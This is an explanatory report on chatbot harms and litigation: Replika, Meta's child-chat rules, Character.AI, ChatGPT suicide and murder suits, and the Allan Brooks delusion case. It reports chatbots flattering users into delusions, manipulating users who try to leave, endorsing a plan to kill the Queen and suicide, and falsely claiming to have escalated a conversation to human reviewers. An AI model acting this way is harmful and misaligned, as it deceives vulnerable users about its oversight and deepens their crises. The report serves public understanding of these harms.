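Complaints increased as Replika's maker, Luka, moved to more sophisticated language models from 2020. They surged around September 2022, when the chatbot's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Luka had also trained its own model on user feedback, so users who enjoyed the flirting may have helped to spread it to those who didn't. A language model can start flirting without anyone planning it, but someone at the company had to build the feature that blurred pictures and charged users to see them.

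These are users' accounts, without transcripts, and the share of reviews that mention harassment isn't the share of users who experienced it. The count may also be too low because, apart from a test set of 500, the researchers did not check the roughly 34,000 reviews that GPT-3.5 had left unflagged. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual features in February 2023.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had written rules that allowed some messages of this kind. The Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz revealed them on 14 August 2025 (Hendrix, 2025, *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*). The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

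Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reports Reuters' findings. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to provide the revised version.

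The rules don't show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children in this way, and according to the document, acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But *The Wall Street Journal* had already reported that the chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. If the people who train a model treat such a reply as acceptable, they have no reason to mark it down, and training won't discourage it.

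### Distress when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot

In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Luka upset a different group of users by removing Replika's erotic roleplay feature worldwide without warning. Many of the subscribers who had used the feature regarded their Replika as a partner. Replikas that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject". Users wrote of "sexual rejection" and "heartbreak", and the moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

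De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated this as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They used software to classify 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 as positive, negative or neutral. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 afterwards, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. They found no comparable shift towards negative posts in the same period of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

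This is good evidence that the change caused the reaction, but weaker evidence of what users were feeling. Sadness was the most common emotion in the posts afterwards, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically reliable. Customers who had lost a feature they paid for had an ordinary reason to be angry. Software that labels posts also can't diagnose anyone's mental health.

The researchers also surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika forums, where the most devoted customers tend to gather. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February get their old companion back.

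OpenAI had a similar experience with a general assistant in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% objected to losing a model that people had built their work around. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

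OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that a further withdrawal was due in February 2026, for outside developers who ran the model in their own software. The paper leans towards interpreting the campaign as grief over an attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. Lai's numbers suggest a mixture of the two, and she also found considerable anger about losing the choice.

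GPT-4o was also the model whose April 2025 update flattered users until OpenAI reversed it. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers users' attachment to the model a safety problem in itself, because a model that is very good at emotional support can lead its users to fight its removal. Withdrawing a model or feature that harms some users may also hurt others who depend on it.

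### Pressure not to leave

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how the apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

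"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" reports that 374 of 1,000 replies to goodbye messages on five companion apps, or 37.4%, were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. A sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which lowers the overall rate to 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Some of these replies are fairly mild, since a human friend might say the same thing. Other manipulative replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, and about 13% used the language of physical restraint.

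To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. The averages were:

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
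| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| The chatbot "grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other replies made them angry enough to write back, usually briefly. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

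The participants were paid and were new to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how these tactics affect someone who has used a companion for a year. The study of the apps also doesn't show whether anyone designed the replies. The researchers point out that companion apps make money when users stay, and that manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, which suggests default behaviour. But a model trained on romantic fiction might well produce a clingy character without being told to. Flourish shows that an app can avoid the behaviour. Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid it, because in a later experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

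### Encouragement of a violent plan

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered when challenged. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he asked whether it still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise."

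The judge, Hilliard (2023), found in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became mentally ill. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot did not prompt the plan or the purchase. But on 22 December he asked Sarai whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

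Sarai had also told Chail on 11 December that his purpose was to live. He later told police he remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The two messages contradict each other as advice, but a devoted girlfriend who admires whatever her partner is proud of and doesn't want him to die could plausibly say both.

Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic held similar views of the chatbot. Dr Brown, who treated Chail, thought he was particularly vulnerable to its encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. The judge concluded that by Christmas Day Chail had lost touch with reality and believed he was communicating with an angel through the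 app. Chail received a nine-year sentence. Replika had not responded to a request for comment when the BBC published its report.

### What caused each case

These cases suggest that product design, such as the decision to charge for romance or withdraw a model, is a fourth kind of cause, alongside the model's training, the operator's instructions and the user's prompting. Most cases involve more than one of the four, and the evidence is uneven. xAI reported testing individual instructions, while most of the other entries below rely on timing, documents or inference.

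| Case | Model's training | Operator's instructions | Product's design | User's prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's abuse, 2024 | Possible, but Google gave no cause | No evidence | No evidence | Ordinary homework questions |
| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | Probable source of some of the material | Main cause, according to xAI | Grok replied in public threads, where it picked up other users' views | Goading in some cases, none in others |
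| Tessa's diet advice, 2023 | Probably shaped the new replies | Unknown | Main cause: an upgrade let it compose replies | Ordinary requests for help |
| Replika's sexual messages, to 2023 | Likely: complaints rose as the models changed | Unknown | Likely: selfies and paid sexual content | Many users had refused |
| Meta's rules on children, 2025 | The rules guided training | The rules permitted romantic talk | The chatbots were on general social networks | Unknown |
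| Loss of Replika's roleplay and of GPT-4o | Helped to create the attachment | Unknown | Main cause: the companies withdrew them | None |
| Companion apps' farewells, 2025 | Possible | Possible | Likely: the apps profit when users stay | A simple goodbye |
| Replika and Chail, 2021 | Likely: a tendency to agree | Unknown | A romantic companion, always available | Strong: he described his plan and sought approval |

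## What is alleged, and what have courts decided, where a user died?

As of early December 2026, no case in this section had reached a verdict. None of these deaths has had a hearing like Jaswant Singh Chail's, in which a judge heard from psychiatrists before deciding what part a chatbot had played in his crime. Most of what the public knows about the deaths comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in which the family's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

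### Pierre and the Chai app

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two in his thirties, whom the press called Pierre, had died by suicide. He had grown very anxious about climate change. For his last six weeks he talked to a chatbot named Eliza on an app called Chai. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a freely available language model, and was unrelated to Weizenbaum's program of the same name.

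According to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*, *La Libre*'s journalists saw the conversations and found that the chatbot, Eliza, almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and seemed to push him deeper into his worries. It told him that he loved it more than he loved his wife. He suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet. When he told it about his suicidal thoughts, it did not try to dissuade him.

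His widow is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist who treated him agrees. The chatbot's founder told *La Libre* that his team was working on safety, and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts would now see a message directing them to prevention services.

This evidence may not establish much. The widow had been worried about her husband's state of mind before the intense conversations began, and the newspaper printed only a small part of six weeks of chat. Journalists at VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, who had known of the case for weeks, asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had a history of psychological problems, had been psychotic or was taking medication. The intermediary called the questions intrusive, and VRT gave up on the interview. A grieving family is entitled to refuse, but an outsider would need those facts to judge the case.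 The psychiatrist presumably knew them, so his opinion counts for more than anyone else's, though it reached the public second-hand and without his reasons. The messages do show that the chatbot failed to discourage a man who had said he was suicidal.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been a heavy user of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google.

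The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave the fullest public account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true.

Garcia alleges that her son started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one playing Daenerys Targaryen. Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the character. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know he used the app. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

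In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character he would come home to her. It answered, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked what would happen if he came right now, and it urged him to. He died shortly afterwards.

Anyone who knows what happened next will read those replies as an invitation to die. A model continuing a love story would also be likely to produce them if nothing prompted it to treat "home" as a euphemism for death. That doesn't clear the company, because Garcia's complaint is partly that it gave a product like this to children.

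In a statement reproduced by the Free Speech Center, Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety. In court it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was not a product. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) lists wrongful death, negligence and product liability among the surviving claims. Conway threw out a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, and she dismissed Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a defendant.

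Google itself remained a defendant. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, the system that Blake Lemoine came to believe was sentient. Garcia alleges that Google staff first built the model underlying Character.AI, that Google supplied computing services the app needed to run, and that Google researchers had warned that users might read too much into such a system's words. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable both as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting.

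No jury tested these allegations. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. Conway had already refused to let the defendants appeal her ruling early, so no higher court reviewed it.

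### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. Neither side disputes that the conversations took place. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in the first case of its kind against the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege in the complaint that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him.

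OpenAI answered in November, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he first used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company also argued that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions.

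The figure of 100 comes from OpenAI, which filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check what else ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral. If the count is right, the danger was plain enough that the chatbot responded to it with a referral more than 100 times, but the conversations continued.

The evidence about Adam's history also helps both sides. It supports OpenAI on causation, because a boy who had been suicidal for years might have died without ever using ChatGPT. But OpenAI knows about that history because Adam typed it into ChatGPT, so the Raines can argue that he had told the company's product exactly how vulnerable he was.

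### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Police in Greenwich, Connecticut, say Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The suit's central allegation is that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Edelson PC (2026), the law firm acting for the estate, describes the suit as the first wrongful death case to connect a chatbot with a homicide.

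Soelberg's own estate then brought a second suit, in federal court. It alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips implanted in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. By this account the chatbot eventually convinced him that his mother was one of them. The same complaint acknowledges that he had gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. (How a chatbot might feed a delusion is the subject of the next section.)

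OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because the first already covered the same events. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's. His ruling was about where the claims could be heard and does not indicate whether they will succeed.

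### The suits of 2026

The early cases against OpenAI mostly concern GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update the company had to withdraw in April 2025. The allegations became more varied as more families sued in 2026. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide, and in March his father brought what Edelson PC calls the first wrongful death suit over Google's Gemini. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

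Sam Nelson's case concerns drug advice rather than suicide. Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, asked ChatGPT how to take illicit drugs safely. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that the chatbot refused at first but over time became willing to discuss doses. On the night he died, in May 2025, he asked it about adding another drug to what he had taken. It warned him that the mixture might be unsafe but then suggested a dose. His mother and her husband sued in May 2026 for wrongful death and the unauthorised practice of medicine. They also want the court to halt ChatGPT Health, a newer service that lets users upload their medical records.

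An OpenAI spokesman replied that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, and that the chatbot was no substitute for medical care. The spokesman also said the company had kept strengthening the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father, Charbel, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that October. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and raised dark ideas about existence without being asked. Charbel Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life lived well, and "flourishing"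 came up 32 times in three sessions.

The father alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself. According to the complaint, as reported in the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. The complaint also alleges that in April ChatGPT helped Mathias set up posts for his social media accounts after he explained that they should go online once he had died.

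OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. If the dates in the complaint are right, Mathias had the March and April conversations with a later model, after the company added the safeguards described at the end of this section. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) also say that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Those are the plaintiff's claims, and teenagers hide a great deal from families and police. Still, OpenAI would find it harder to argue here, as it did in the Raine case, that the user was at risk before he used the chatbot.

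Later in October the parents of Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death earlier in the year. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they, like Nelson's family, accuse the chatbot of effectively practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI's general position is that ChatGPT does not replace medical care, as it said in its reply about Nelson.

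### Proceeding No. 5431

Most of the private cases against OpenAI are now before one judge. California lets its courts coordinate similar lawsuits from different counties so that a single judge can handle the shared evidence and legal questions. Each case remains separate, with its own facts and damages.

In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked for lawsuits over ChatGPT to be coordinated before one judge. Four were families of people who had died, and three were users who said ChatGPT had harmed them. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. On 3 February 2026, a judge granted it for twelve cases, including the Raines' and the estate's, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), No. 5431. He also paused all twelve until a coordination judge took over.

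That judge, Ethan Schulman, had about two dozen suits by July, and lawyers told him the number could soon reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation to go on for years. In August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee and warned them not to duplicate effort, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, The San Francisco Focal counted 33 cases.

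Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, because of suits by state governments, judges in nine other states will consider many of the same claims at the same time as Schulman, which makes conflicting rulings quite likely.

### What the families have to prove

The claims are old ones, developed for things like cars and cigarettes. Their details vary from state to state, but roughly they work like this:

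| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How the families apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unsafe in ordinary or foreseeable use, and the defect caused harm. Under strict liability, the maker's care is irrelevant. | Flattery, human mannerisms and a memory for intimate details made users dependent. |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a risk and didn't tell users. | Nobody told users or parents that the chatbot could worsen a crisis. |
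| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable company would, and this caused harm. | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out without proper testing. |
| Wrongful death | A wrong such as those above caused a death, for which relatives can then claim. | The user, or in Adams's case the user's mother, died. |

Plaintiffs usually bring several claims because each has a different weak point. Joshua Enneking's mother, for example, also sues under California's consumer protection law and for encouragement of suicide. She makes the unusual allegation that ChatGPT had indicated to her son that certain messages would reach a human reviewer and could bring the police. According to Tech Justice Law, he spent hours sending such messages before he died in August 2025, and no such review system existed. If the transcript confirms this, it would be a false statement about how the product worked, and a court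 could judge it without ruling on the chatbot's tone.

### Is a chatbot's output a product or protected speech?

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. If ChatGPT is a service, the families can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that OpenAI was careless. The families also face the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. Judges have long thrown out lawsuits that blame a book, film or game for a death.

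Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, told *The New York Times* (in the report The Star reprinted) that the cases are hard because they fall "on the line between speech and a product". The question is whether a chatbot is more like a book, which consumer protection law generally does not cover, or a blender, which the manufacturer must make safe.

Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output should be treated as speech, like a book. In a passage quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, the company's lawyers wrote that courts had consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, even where a minor had died. Judge Conway accepted part of this argument. A chatbot has no free speech rights of its own, since it isn't a person, but its users may have a right to receive what it produces. She ruled that the company could defend that right for them, much as a court had once let a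 beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers.

She then said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but in her view they had not explained how it resembled them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, plot and dialogue, and the defendants had not shown why words strung together by a language model do the same.

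FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force. Daenerys's lines were dialogue spoken by a character, whatever produced them, and readers understood them that way. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, offers the argument that Conway found missing. He attributes the speech to the people at the company who, like a publisher, choose what goes into the model and what comes out, rather than to the chatbot. But those people don't know what the chatbot will write, and the companies have been keen to say so. That makes it awkward for them to claim authorship of a message in one lawsuit while calling it an unpredictable output in another.

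Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's ruling that Character.AI is a product as far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Some allegations are easy to classify. An allegation about a missing age check concerns the app's design, while one about a character's opinion on death concerns an expression within the app.

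Sycophancy is much harder to classify as design or speech. OpenAI's training choices determine how readily ChatGPT agrees with people, so it looks like a design feature. But users encounter it only in the words of each reply, and a court order to make the chatbot less agreeable would restrict what it may say. OpenAI made that objection in the Raine case, arguing that a ban on discussing self-harm would violate the First Amendment.

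Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so it is uncertain how they will rule. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The article also describes how judges have disagreed about social media. In 2023 a California judge found Facebook to be more like a service and dismissed a design claim, while a federal judge in the same state decided to consider each feature separately. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

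Social media companies have another defense, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. OpenAI also invoked it in the Raine case, but it applies poorly to ChatGPT because the replies come from OpenAI's own model, not from another user.

The National Law Review notes that plaintiffs claiming a design defect often have to describe a safer design that the maker could have used, which is difficult when no line of code corresponds to a particular reply. On sycophancy, at least, the families can point to a safer design, because OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update within days.

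### How can anyone prove causation when the user was already at risk?

Goldman thinks the companies also have a good argument about causation. He told the *Times* that in most of these cases nobody can trace the harm to one cause. He is probably right, but the law doesn't usually require a single cause. In California a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and the victim's unusual fragility doesn't by itself excuse the defendant. The companies have a stronger argument in cases of suicide, because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which can relieve a defendant of responsibility, although there are exceptions.

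Even "a substantial factor" implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the two sides tend to make different comparisons. OpenAI in effect asks what would have happened to Adam Raine without ChatGPT, and points to his years of suicidal thoughts. His parents can ask what would have happened with a safer ChatGPT that had stopped the conversation or got a human involved. That seems the fairer comparison for a design claim, but the question is no easier to answer, because nobody knows what he would have done after the chatbot stopped replying.

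We can't conclude from the number of lawsuits, whether 33 or 50, that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and among that many people, some would die by suicide in any week even if the chatbot had no effect. People in despair may also be more likely to confide in it.

A single case can still be strong, because the families have a dated record of the person's thoughts and the chatbot's replies, which is rare after a suicide. A transcript might show that someone was wavering, received a reply that argued for death, and then stopped wavering, or it might equally show that the person had already decided and ignored the replies. Readers can't tell which happened from short excerpts in a complaint, which is why the sealed transcripts matter so much in the Raine case.

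The order of events is more helpful in some cases than in others for judging whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Pierre was troubled before he met Eliza. Sewell Setzer was diagnosed after he started using Character.AI, which his mother sees as cause and effect, but mood disorders often first appear in adolescence. Mathias Habib had no known history of such problems. The Wan case may turn out to be the simplest because the alleged chain is physical: advice to reduce a medicine, a reduced dose, and a death from the illness that the medicine controlled. If the records confirm each step, the court would not have to determine anyone's state of mind, but it would still have to ask whether a doctor was involved and what warnings ChatGPT gave.

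When the user harms someone else, there is one more step between the chatbot and the harm. Three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second defence would be weaker in the Adams case, because the estate complains of false beliefs that the chatbot allegedly endorsed.

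### What the companies changed afterwards

The simplest safeguard is crisis referral, in which software looks for signs of suicidal thinking and the chatbot responds with a helpline number or advice to seek help. Chai's founder added it after Pierre died. ChatGPT already had it when Adam Raine was using it, and by OpenAI's count it directed him to help more than 100 times. Referrals may well save some people, but Raine's case suggests that they aren't enough when the user can close the message and continue the same conversation. A user's distress can also make a model less reliable, as the experiments on persona drift showed.

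After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and set up a council of outside experts, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. These controls help only if a parent sees a reason to turn them on. Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI. Charbel Habib told The San Francisco Focal that he had known his son used ChatGPT and had not been worried.

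OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. It needs no action from parents. Software estimates whether a person is probably under 18 from their account and habits, such as the times of day they are active. If so, it applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and romantic roleplay. An adult mistaken for a minor can prove their age, but a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the adult version and has no reason to complain, which makes that mistake much harder for the company to notice.

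Character.AI went furthest, first limiting users under 18 to two hours a day of open-ended conversation with its characters, then ending those conversations for them in November 2025. They can still use other features, such as making short videos. The ban prevents relationships like the one Sewell Setzer had with the Daenerys character, if the company can tell who is under 18. It also affects teenagers whose conversations were harmless, and some may move to a service with fewer rules.

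Meetali Jain, the lawyer who founded Tech Justice Law and helped bring the Setzer case, told Nelson's family that publicity had not changed OpenAI's behaviour but that a lawsuit could. Character.AI's decision is her best example. It fits her claim because it came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway let the case proceed, although lawmakers and journalists were also pressing the company during that period. Of these measures, only the referral messages would have applied to Pierre, Soelberg or Nelson, because all three were adults.

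## How can a chatbot draw a user into a delusion?

Allan Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that over three weeks ChatGPT had convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He recovered and shared his chat logs, which he calls "a diary of my unravelling", so outsiders can follow his case much more closely than the deaths in the previous section.

### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

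Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living outside Toronto, with no history of mental illness, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. He spent 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 21 days.

According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son on 6 May 2025 and asked ChatGPT about it that night. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. The chatbot called this "incredibly insightful", and within 36 messages of his first question it told him he had "pierced the veil". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he had never finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

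Brooks called the chatbot Lawrence. It gave the name "chronoarithmics" to his idea that numbers change over time, and soon claimed to have used the idea to break the codes that protect banks and governments. It urged him to warn the authorities, so on 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. Almost nobody replied. Two days later the chatbot told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking for a black van before he left the house.

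Brooks had doubts throughout. He repeatedly asked whether he was crazy, and on 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a "role-playing loop". It said no. When he told it that it had become a "hype man", it agreed. When his brother suggested that he had delusions of grandeur, the chatbot wrote a long message with a section on why he didn't. Brooks had also sent screenshots to four old friends, who found the new mathematics exciting.

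He consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he presented the discovery as a hypothetical case in a new chat, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was true. Gemini's two answers may have differed because his questions did. The second chat also began with an empty context window, while ChatGPT's held much of its earlier story.

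Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had done so and that a person was reviewing his case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs, knew that ChatGPT could not report itself, and OpenAI confirmed this. Adler also ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. They rated 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was.

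OpenAI called it "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it was still improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 "glazes too much". The company withdrew it about a week before Brooks asked his question about pi, so the version that praised him was presumably the older one OpenAI had restored. The update therefore seems to have exaggerated a tendency that was already there. Milton points to another change from the same month, which let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. Brooks had told it that he always felt destined for something greater, and a chatbot that can look this up can flatter him more precisely. Nobody has tested whether access to his earlier chats made the difference.

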